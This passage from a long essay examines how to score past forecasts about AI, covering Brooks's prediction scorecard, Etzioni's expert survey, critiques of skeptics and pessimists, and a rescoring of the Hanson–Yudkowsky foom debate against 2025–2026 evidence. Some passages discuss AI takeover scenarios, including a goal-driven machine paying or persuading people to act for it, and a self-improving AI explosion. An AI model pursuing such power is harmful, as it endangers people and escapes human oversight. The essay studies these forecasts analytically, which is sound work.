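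Even the "yes" depends on a generous reading. Brooks had predicted that the next big thing would be something beyond deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers. But language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself says in the same scorecard that they are built on such networks with many more layers. A stricter marker could count the prediction as a miss because language models are deep learning on a larger scale. Brooks was stricter about his prediction of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, where he marked himself too optimistic although some chatbots could already save notes about earlier conversations.

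Brooks's scoring also favours skeptics. Of the 20 dates in his robotics and AI table, 13 are "no earlier than" predictions. These can fail only if the event happens early, so a person who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would have done very well so far. Brooks is open about this. He now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040, but he still expects to mark his prediction that people would use cargo there "no earlier than 2032" as "not wrong". The scorecard is therefore good evidence that Brooks was more accurate than enthusiasts who promised these things sooner, but it can't show that he was more accurate than someone even more skeptical.

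Judging a prediction also depends on how its terms are defined. In 2025 Brooks introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have arrived early but isn't what people promised. His main example is the driverless taxi. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can tell a car what to do when it has trouble, and gig workers go out to shut doors that customers left open. Brooks thinks this justifies calling his prediction accurate. Anyone checking Etzioni's warning signs would also have to decide whether such taxis count, since one of the signs was the fully self-driving car.

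In mid-2026, Brooks decided to keep writing an update each January but to drop the long tables, because few of his dates fall in the next several years and many technologies had gone in directions that nobody expected in 2018. To prepare for this, he marked seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time, which left 19 open, five of them "not in my lifetime".

For one of the seven, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He made this test harder for himself by agreeing to count taxis with remote human help, but he still considered the prediction safe because Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He also marked two robotics predictions as correct 18 months early, because he had seen no real progress on robots that can care for elderly people or carry parcels into a house. He is probably right, but marking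 a prediction before its date relies on a second prediction. This can easily go wrong, as it did with his prediction that tourist flights to the edge of space would be more than weekly by 2026. He introduces it as one that events had guaranteed to be correct, then explains that the flights have stopped and that he was too optimistic.

### Whether a roboticist's dates bear on AI risk

None of the 14 entries in Brooks's table for robotics and AI mentions harm to people or loss of control. Six describe robots, and five describe what researchers, journalists or investors would come to think. Only three are about AI in general: the next big thing, the conversational agent, and a system with the continuous existence of a mouse. Brooks says he was predicting speeds, such as how quickly research ideas appear and companies deploy a technology on a large scale. The table shows he was good at judging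 how slowly machines would learn to handle the physical world, which is a different skill from judging what software would do.

The dates do matter to Brooks's own case for staying calm. In 2014 he argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He thought this would most likely take centuries. If machines acquire these abilities much sooner, he loses his reason for staying calm. His prediction that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030 is a test of his timeline for the second ability.

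A skeptic's forecast that AI is far off doesn't test what the pessimists believed. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to Brooks's essay and to a review by the philosopher John Searle, complained that both men had confused how severe the risk was with how soon it would arrive. Bostrom, whose book had started the public argument, expected human-level AI later than the experts he surveyed did. They gave it a 90% chance by about 2070, and he thought they put too little probability on its taking until 2100 or beyond. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who wanted more work on the danger also said that their dates were later than those of most AI scientists. They wanted to start early because they expected the safety research to take decades. MIRI's reply likewise said that learning AI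 was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AI were 250 years away.

The reply also quoted Russell, who said the concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness or malice. A machine that makes very good decisions while pursuing a badly chosen goal doesn't need to hate anyone to do harm, and it may not need hands if it can pay or persuade people to act for it.

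Brooks had supported his view with a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else. He concluded that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, found it curious that Brooks then announced with great confidence that AI was too far away to worry about. That confidence conflicts with Brooks's own conclusion, because someone who is only guessing at the date can't be sure it is far off.

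So readers would learn more about risk from Brooks's failed predictions than from his successful ones. If human-level AI arrived in the 2030s, the reassurance he offered in 2014 would have been wrong. But if it took until 2100, Bostrom could say he had allowed for that.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni tried to speak for others in his field as well as himself. In 2016, when he was running the Allen Institute for AI, news stories based on Bostrom's surveys of experts annoyed him. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows that March. Fellows are people who have contributed to the field, usually for at least ten years. The questionnaire gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically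 every field, and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

Eighty fellows replied, a 41% response rate. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September, with a subtitle stating that few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity".

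Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. He had treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and inferred that people who gave this answer were not worried. But Russell was one of the 80 and had given that answer, so one of the best-known people warning about AI was counted as evidence that experts weren't concerned. Dafoe and Russell added that, by the same logic, people should ignore climate change, and that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

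Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference. The 20 fellows who answered "never" were capability skeptics, at least about superintelligence, but we can't place the other 60 in either camp without knowing what they thought would happen next.

Their figure for expert opinion is less reliable than they made it sound. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 people on that list had responded, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The figure also combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance. Better evidence comes from the survey that Grace and colleagues ran that year with Dafoe's help, described in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

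In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear of a catastrophe.

Journalists had also been choosing a few researchers to speak for the experts. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Alexander objected to a story that quoted "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers" as all the other stories, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two leaders in machine learning. He answered with a list of researchers who had taken the risk seriously. The list proves that such researchers existed, but he had selected them too, so it can't show whether Ng and LeCun were in the minority.

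### What fame does to a sample

Luu's results for Zitron don't carry over to the optimists of earlier years, but anyone scoring a well-known skeptic of any period will face the same problems.

A scorer who picks the most widely cited skeptic will probably make skeptics look worse than they are. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that the surest way to build a following is to take clear, strong positions that leave no room for doubt. If Zalewski is right, famous skeptics will tend to be bolder than ordinary ones, and bold predictions fail more often. Luu recommends another AI critic, whitequark, for sound reasoning, and notes that whitequark has a much smaller audience than Zitron. The same problem applies to pessimists, since Yudkowsky is both the best known and one of the most confident.

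Luu distrusted the forum list of Zitron's failed predictions partly because its compiler seemed to share the forum's wish for faster AI. After checking, he didn't think the compiler had picked especially bad predictions, although some were among the more absurd-sounding ones. He couldn't tell whether the compiler had misreported the prediction about OpenAI out of bias or by honest mistake. So he also looked at less striking predictions. This is a good test of any hostile list, because the list is misleading if the person it criticizes did much better on the predictions it left out.

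He relied on ChatGPT for his own list, and most of the misreadings he caught when he checked the posts would have made Zitron look wrong. Without that check, he would have been unfair to Zitron while believing his method was neutral. A chatbot's list also has no sampling frame, so nobody can say which posts the chatbot considered or why it chose these predictions, and it may favour predictions that others have already quoted. Asking for every prediction in a fixed set of posts would be better, because a reader could then check for omissions.

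Luu did not list false statements about the present, since they are not predictions. He also left out claims that were almost bound to come true. Including such claims can make a score misleading, though leaving them out may look like a way of making someone seem less accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, averages the squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If a pundit makes ten bold predictions with 99% confidence and gets them all wrong, the score is 0.98, close to the worst possible. If the pundit also makes 990 predictions as safe as "this company will either cover its costs or it won't", the score falls to about 0.01, which looks superb even though the predictions people read the pundit for were all wrong.

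A subtler bias arises because scorers can only mark checkable predictions, so the sample will lean towards the period when an author was most specific. After some of his predictions had failed, Zitron wrote that attaching dates to them wasn't very useful, and Luu found that Zitron made fewer dated claims from then on. If authors become vaguer because they were wrong, their scored record will cover their worst years and leave out the more cautious ones that followed.

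Luu expected to have made errors himself. The AI models ChatGPT and Claude found some minor ones before he published, and a reader later persuaded him that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He thought a team of people marking the predictions independently would do better, but doubted anyone would want to make the effort.

### What Open Philanthropy believed

Institutions can be misread in the same way as camps. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the foundation Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. Few people would call it optimistic about AI, since it funded work on the danger. But Yudkowsky considered any estimate below 10% far too low, and the foundation looked complacent to him.

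Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, invited people to correct his account of what Open Philanthropy had believed about AI. He thought that the foundation and Oxford's effective altruists had expected transformative AI to arrive late and pose little risk, and had let those beliefs control their funding. He cited two reports as typical examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when AI would transform the world by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities found in biology. Her median date was about 30 years away. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith later put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of dividing the catastrophe into many steps and multiplying their probabilities, which can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, six steps at 60% each come to about 5%.

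Yudkowsky had a better reason than most for treating two reports as a foundation's view. He recalled staff telling him that the reports were representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on something like them. If so, the reports would have been influential whether or not most of the staff agreed with them. He said he would change his mind only if people with other views had controlled substantial funding, or if the foundation had put its reputation behind those views.

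Many of the replies to Yudkowsky's post were about what people had believed. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord gave results from an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Bostrom didn't take part. Each person drew a curve showing when they expected human-level AI, without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight expected it within 18 years, so Yudkowsky's description of Oxford was wrong for most of this group. The philosopher William MacAskill had expected AI later than Ord did, and his view would not have represented the majority. He wrote that people shouldn't treat him as "a stand-in" for effective altruists at Oxford.

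But these were not Open Philanthropy's staff, and the exercise did not cover grants. People with inside knowledge discussed this on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had also posted his question. One wrote that most of the people who worked on AI grants had put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. Another thought that most of the foundation's money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at scenarios where AI came earlier and was riskier than Yudkowsky described, partly because many staff thought they could do more good if AI came early.

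If so, nobody could have inferred the foundation's beliefs from its grants either. A funder might give AI only a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, but think a grant would do five times as much good in that case. The early scenario would then account for more than half of the grant's expected value (0.2 × 5 = 1, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8), so the funder would sensibly spend as if AI were close while believing it probably wasn't.

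Yudkowsky did not accept that Open Philanthropy's openness to other views settled anything. One participant in the discussion pointed out that all the prizes in the foundation's contest for essays that might change its views went to people arguing for later dates or lower risk. A list of grants made before ChatGPT, sorted by the scenario each was meant for, would be better evidence than a contest or anyone's memory.

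Even Cotra's date is hard to grade. A March episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) calls her forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s no longer plausible, though it praises her for foreseeing the AI boom. Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that Cotra had been predicting something else, "transformative" AI, which she defined as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. Barnett still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for that, and his own was about 2045. Quoting the date without the definition makes Cotra look more mistaken than she may turn out to be. She also expected spending on AI training to rise faster than professional forecasters did. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that she had expected companies to spend $1 billion on training a single model by 2025, while forecasters asked in 2022 expected only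 $35 million by 2024.

Some of these beliefs were never published. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who wanted to take early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous. If this was common, the public record overrepresented late dates, because people who expected early ones had a reason to keep quiet. A scorer can fairly judge Cotra by what she published, but would need Open Philanthropy's internal records to say what the foundation believed.

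## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as the only source

The evidence for what Open Philanthropy believed comes partly from memories and private records, but Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in public and their whole exchange is in print. Garfinkel had taken one striking passage from the debate. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) guarded against cherry-picking by taking all the predictions from a single document, the book that MIRI published in 2013. It runs to about 700 pages and contains the 2008 blog posts, a transcript of the 2011 live debate, and later summaries by both men.

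1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson, depending on how a reader weighted the topics.

### The rule and the test

1a3orn scored only predictions that strong evidence had become available about in the roughly fifteen years since the debate began, and mostly kept to those the book makes more than once. 1a3orn admitted to skimming the parts about the origin of life and the morality of taking over the world, and thought missing an important statement was a more likely mistake than badly misjudging one.

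A debate also tends to supply rival forecasts of the same things. On page 224 of the book, Hanson remarks that to score forecasts he would want both somebody else's forecasts for comparison and a probability for each one, but he and Yudkowsky seldom gave probabilities.

1a3orn asked whose reader would have been more surprised by what happened. The standard measure of surprise at an event is −log₂(*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability someone gave it, so an event with a 50% chance carries one bit and an event with a 25% chance carries two. Hanson uses this measure on page 24, where he says that a break in the historical pattern of economic growth would give him "one or two bits of surprise". If an event surprises Yudkowsky's reader by three bits and Hanson's by one, it favours Hanson by 2², or 4 to 1. Without probabilities, 1a3orn had to estimate the surprise from the tone of each passage.

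### Five easier calls

The Cyc project tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter millions of facts by hand. On page 227 Hanson praises "a knowledge base with a truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". Yudkowsky replies on the next page that Cyc is "composed almost entirely of fake knowledge". 1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, because the best AI systems need nothing from it. Hanson had allowed that other designs might work better, but he also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, believed. Knowledge did turn out to matter a great deal, but the projects got it from ordinary text.

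A brain emulation is a detailed scan of someone's brain, running on a computer. On page 26 Hanson cites trends suggesting that emulation would take two to six decades, and writes, "I guess emulation will come first." Yudkowsky expected AI written by programmers to arrive earlier. 1a3orn sided with Yudkowsky but gave this little weight, since Hanson thought emulation only slightly more likely to come first and both men were very unsure of the dates. Hanson's range, counted from 2008, is 2028 to 2068, so his dates could still prove right, although he seems to have been wrong about which would come first.

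Progress will tend to spread through the economy if AI systems can pass on what they have learned, while one system is more likely to race ahead alone if they can't. Yudkowsky imagines two AIs that see an apple for the first time and each form their own concept of it, so that their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language" (p. 278). Hanson answers that new technologies begin in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then converge (p. 339). AI designs did converge on neural networks, and mostly on the transformer. Developers now reuse one network's internal representations in another, and can merge two variants of an image model by averaging the numbers they learned in training. 1a3orn called Hanson "the clear winner" on this question.

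Several readers disagreed. One had expected the opposite verdict, because language models can make little use of each other's internal representations. Another pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. A passage on page 279 that 1a3orn doesn't quote supports them. In it, Yudkowsky expects a new AI program to take some standard examples and "redo all the cognitive work of learning on its own", which is roughly how companies train large language models. Other readers replied that averaging also works on language models that share a starting point, and that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4.

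**Sharing improvements.** Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether improvements to an AI's code, like its knowledge, would spread between projects. Yudkowsky writes on page 281 that if AI projects have incompatible designs, as they did in 2008, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread." Hanson writes on page 341 that "Loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups". 1a3orn thought Hanson was entirely correct, since a better transformer helps with speech, images and language. Events didn't refute Yudkowsky's conditional claim, because the designs didn't stay incompatible, but he was wrong to expect that they would.

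**Algorithms versus compute.** Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (page 257). Hanson wrote, "New architecture deserves only small credit for recent success" (page 497, quoted by 1a3orn). 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky had been quite wrong about what may be the central trend in modern AI. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that developers used for training runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000.

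Yudkowsky's desktop figure referred to the smallest machine that a very good program would need, and he called it "a very rough eyeball estimate". He later attributed AI's heavy use of computing power to the "cognitive limitations" of researchers. Nobody can check that until somebody writes the better program. 1a3orn instead scored how much computing power a person who trusted Yudkowsky in 2008 would have expected researchers to use, which is easier to check.

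### What counts as one prediction

If each of the five calls counts once, Hanson wins 3 to 2. But 1a3orn writes that the question about sharing improvements "mirrors the one above" about sharing learned content. Yudkowsky connects them too, arguing on page 280 that the same barriers would block both. Merging the two questions makes the score 2 to 2.

Double counting can exaggerate the evidence for one side. Suppose Yudkowsky's reader gave AI designs a 20% chance of converging, Hanson's reader gave them 80%, and both readers expected knowledge and improvements to spread if the designs converged. If knowledge and improvements then both spread, the evidence favours Hanson by 80/20, or 4 to 1. A scorer who treats them as separate successes will multiply 4 by 4 and get 16 to 1, even though the readers disagreed only about convergence.

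The prediction about learned content should still count separately, but for less than a full point. Yudkowsky thought that even AIs with identical code would struggle to exchange what they had learned, so this prediction also tests a belief that doesn't depend on whether designs converge.

Splitting predictions changes the score as easily as merging them, even if nobody changes their mind about what happened. Yudkowsky's reply about Cyc contains two claims, that Cyc doesn't really know anything and that nobody could build a mind by adding more facts of the same kind. Counting those separately turns the five calls into six and makes the score 3 to 3. Splitting Cyc and also merging the two calls about sharing puts Yudkowsky ahead, 3 to 2. Yudkowsky's view of computing power also contains two claims, that algorithms matter more and that a mind doesn't need a big machine. Splitting only that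 call gives Hanson a 4 to 2 win.

1a3orn went beyond the count and suggested giving the prediction about computing power a little more weight than the one about Cyc. That is reasonable, because much more of the debate depends on the role of computing power. Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team in a basement requires algorithms to be enough, while Hanson could concede the point about Cyc and keep nearly all of the rest of his argument.

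The overlap also weakens a lesson that 1a3orn drew about method. Hanson preferred to reason with economic concepts that had already predicted successfully, while Yudkowsky relied more on concepts he had worked out himself. 1a3orn thought the results supported Hanson's policy, since economic theory had led him to expect AI designs to converge and improvements to spread. But those are the two predictions that mirror each other. Hanson's wrong guess about brain emulation also came from a cautious method, since he had extended existing trends and accepted what most older AI researchers told him about their field's slow progress.

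### Harder calls, and texts outside the book

1a3orn found three more disagreements that depended heavily on how generously one read each man.

One disagreement was about how much AI would need the knowledge that people have already built up. Hanson said on page 342 that AI developers must find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more, and pointed out that humans had overtaken animals that had a head start of millions of years. In 2017, after AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games, Yudkowsky wrote that this looked "a heck of a lot more like the Yudkowskian" hypothesis than Hanson's. Hanson replied that it was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge.

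Yudkowsky's comments appeared four years after the book, but a scorer can still use AlphaGo Zero, because choosing a fixed text limits which predictions count, not which events can test them. The scorer could still cherry-pick the events, though. Yudkowsky picked a board game, and 1a3orn answered with GPT-4, which learned from a large share of everything people have written, and with programs that play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. The StarCraft II program needed human data to get started, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself; 1a3orn believed that both had needed human data. 1a3orn gave the point to neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky.

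Another disagreement was about whether simple AI designs would handle many kinds of task. In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and still manage to design cars. He said that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist, and that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's own position was. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but did not find the argument. The nearest passage, on page 277, says that an AI able to do biology research could also learn many other jobs. That prediction is about the breadth of an AI's abilities, and is compatible with either a simple or a complicated design.

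Because the debate is preserved in a book, readers can search the text instead of trusting Yudkowsky's memory of a conversation more than ten years old. This matters because 1a3orn found that what people remembered of the debate differed from what the book contains. But a failed search doesn't prove that Yudkowsky never made the argument. He wrote a great deal elsewhere in those years, and may have made it there or in conversation.

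The last of the harder calls was whether AI would come from a few big insights or many small ones. During the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten more were needed: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either" (page 445). Five pages later, Hanson said a basement project would need many powerful insights to take over the world, and Yudkowsky replied that it might need only one or two. Hanson thought useful tools also require "thousands of small insights" (page 10). 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as GPT-3 with a hundred small improvements. One reader objected that the transformer was a simple idea and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using more computing power.

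### Passages left in the book

1a3orn also planned a section of suggestive points that fell just short of being predictions, but dropped nearly all of it because it might look like an attempt to influence the result. Even with only one book, someone has to decide which of its 700 pages matter, and some passages that 1a3orn doesn't quote would change the reader's impression.

On page 341, just after a passage that 1a3orn does quote, Hanson calls it "pure fantasy" to think that "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" could create human-level intelligence. Many readers will hear that as a confident rejection of the method behind GPT-4. Hanson could answer that human writing isn't raw data, because it is the inherited knowledge he said AI would need.

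Yudkowsky has an equally awkward passage on page 344, where he recounts being asked whether he was using neural networks and answering, "I think emphatically not." Two pages later he lists proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence, including buying a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and running the best neural network programs on it. He says two of the other proposals, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work, but doesn't say this of the supercomputer.

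Other passages count in Yudkowsky's favour. On page 278 he doubts that people will build many specialised AIs that can match a human only when they work together, and the leading systems of the 2020s are generalists. On page 453 he imagines a program that "sucked all that content that it was interested in off the Internet". This fits modern AI well, and it doesn't fit 1a3orn's summary of his position, which was that human knowledge is unimportant.

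Before criticizing Hanson's scenario on page 276, Yudkowsky warns that he "may well be criticizing a straw misrepresentation", and adds that Hanson had done the same to him. One reader who went back to the book after seeing 1a3orn's scores thought Yudkowsky came off better. That reader considered Yudkowsky's dismissal of large neural networks a major mistake but thought most of his other arguments could be repaired. Another took the disagreement itself as a bad sign, writing that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue over whether it came true after the time for it has passed.

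### The calls in late 2026

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 leaves most of the scores alone but changes some of the margins.

| Question | 1a3orn's call in 2023 | On evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| AI before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, narrowly | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
| Exchanging learned content | Hanson | Depends on what counts as an exchange |
| Sharing improvements | Hanson | Hanson, but with long delays |
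| Algorithms versus compute | Hanson | Hanson, by less |
| Value of human-made content | Undecided | Undecided, but better for Yudkowsky |
| Simple, general designs | No clear prediction | Yudkowsky on generality, no clear prediction on simplicity |
| Few or many insights | Leaning to Hanson | Undecided |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best new evidence on computing power in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing power used in training grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. In powers of ten, algorithms contributed 4.3 and computing power 7, so algorithms account for about 38% of the total. That share is large, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's view that algorithms matter much more than computing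 power.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well. Even with estimates for features they had not tested, they accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Most of the rest seems to come from algorithms that help more as computing power increases. For example, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

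This makes the basement project less plausible, since somebody with a small computer would benefit little from the best ideas. One of 1a3orn's readers suggested, as a thought experiment, that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress quite quickly with today's papers and the computers they already had. The measurements suggest that they would have gained much less than the figure of 22,000 implies.

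Other evidence is more favorable to Yudkowsky. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms improved efficiency between four- and eightfold a year, depending on the family of models used. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of about 4.1-fold a year for growth in the computing power behind notable models. Together, these figures would mean that algorithms deserve between half and 60% of the credit. But the estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that an algorithm improves efficiency equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be false.

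The most recent jump doesn't settle the matter either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought the most likely explanation was a combination of OpenAI fixing problems with its training, two years of ordinary research producing results at once, and spare computing power.

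The verdict on insights changes most. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer and a better way of dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text supplied 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds a third large step, reasoning models, which caused progress to speed up on three of its four measures. Three big steps in about ten years is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But in a passage that 1a3orn quotes from page 144, Hanson had expected "many small-scope insights and a few large-scope" ones, which describes the results just as well. His claim looks wrong only to someone who has read just the line about thousands of small insights.

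Reasoning models are also evidence about how valuable human-made content is. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for success, so practice added a lot that copying people had not. But both models had first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson said they would have to.

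Whether AI systems exchange learned content is harder to judge than it was in 2023. Developers often train one model on another's output, which is called distillation. The practice is common enough that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had to exclude distilled models from part of its analysis. Hanson can count this as a trade in knowledge, but Yudkowsky can reply that the new model still has to do its own learning from the text, even though a machine wrote it.

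Improvements do spread between companies, but slowly. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's had done the same only in late 2025. He suspected that the same improvement had reached the two companies at different times. Hanson was right that rivals would catch up, but a delay of about a year would matter a great deal if an AI could outgrow the world in weeks.

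### The question nobody could score

1a3orn's rule excluded foom, the main subject of the debate, because no strong evidence about it had arrived by 2023. Foom is also one of the few subjects for which the book contains probabilities. On page 26, Hanson puts the chance that a single AI will suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and says Yudkowsky seems to put it above 10%.

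Suppose Hanson gave foom a probability of exactly 1% and Yudkowsky gave it exactly 10%. If foom happened, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 10 to 1, but if it never happened, the evidence would favour Hanson by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Readers can therefore learn more about Hanson's judgment from the smaller questions that 1a3orn scored than from the absence of foom.

The book isn't consistent about how long foom would take, either. Yudkowsky defines "fast" on page 235 as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But on page 408, when Hanson raises the possibility of a two-year foom, Yudkowsky replies that it would still be local and that a project could perhaps keep the secret that long. A scorer using page 235 could declare him wrong much sooner than one using page 408.

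On page 249 he also predicts that an AI working on its own design will either stop improving almost at once or explode, because anything in between would need an unlikely balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found the twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. So far this is neither a halt nor an explosion, though people still do part of the work. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, AI's contribution is also smaller than METR thinks.

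Gundlach and colleagues' findings might also count against an explosion, since an AI that improved its algorithms without getting more computers would miss part of the benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees in principle but expects a small effect. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, so their figures include little of the gain that comes only from bigger computers.

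### Whether either man was typical

Hanson was an odd representative for people who thought AI was safe. On page 25 he lists several points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would have "almost unprecedented impact and risk", it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should be working on how to make it friendly. He even tells Yudkowsky on page 415 that he approves of his working on plans for an all-powerful AI, and objects only that the scenario might take too much attention away from others. Brooks would have accepted very little of this. (Hanson later became more skeptical himself, and by 2019 he thought AI was at least a century away.)

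1a3orn reported that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1%. A reader called this a common misconception and remembered Hanson giving about a 30% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. If the reader is right, the debate was between two risk pessimists.

Yudkowsky was also unusual. Hanson writes on page 354 that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky, and in those years he still hoped to build a self-improving AI himself. Yudkowsky's losses on sharing and computing power count against the idea that a small project could get ahead of the rest of the world, but not against Christiano, who never held that idea.

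None of the five easier calls is about harm. Someone could accept all of 1a3orn's verdicts and still think AI will probably kill everyone, after a gradual rise in which many companies copy one another and spend fortunes on computers.

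## How different choices of texts reverse the verdict

1a3orn's result for the Foom debate changed by only a point or two when a reader counted the predictions differently. But choosing different authors and years can reverse a verdict, as happened with two overlapping groups of people.

Matthews bases his verdict on the 2015 effective altruism conference. He went thinking of the movement as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people", but the main panel featured Bostrom, Soares, Russell and Elon Musk talking about an AI takeover. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good. In 2026 he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong and that the people he met were right to take AI seriously.

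*A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok 2023) looks at an older group, an online circle of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s. Tabarrok counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among its prominent members. He revisits 1995 forecasts in which seven Extropians, including the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines would eat asteroids and reproduce. Neither exists in 2026, so any of the seven who expected one by now was wrong.

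Matthews knows about these forecasts but still thinks reasoning about the distant future from first principles is "fraught with difficulties", and he cites Tabarrok's work as a case of it "going badly wrong". He then says such reasoning worked "shockingly well" for AI, without explaining why it succeeded in one case and failed in the other. Part of the explanation is that he and Tabarrok judged different people, in different years, on different kinds of claim.

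### Different people, years and claims

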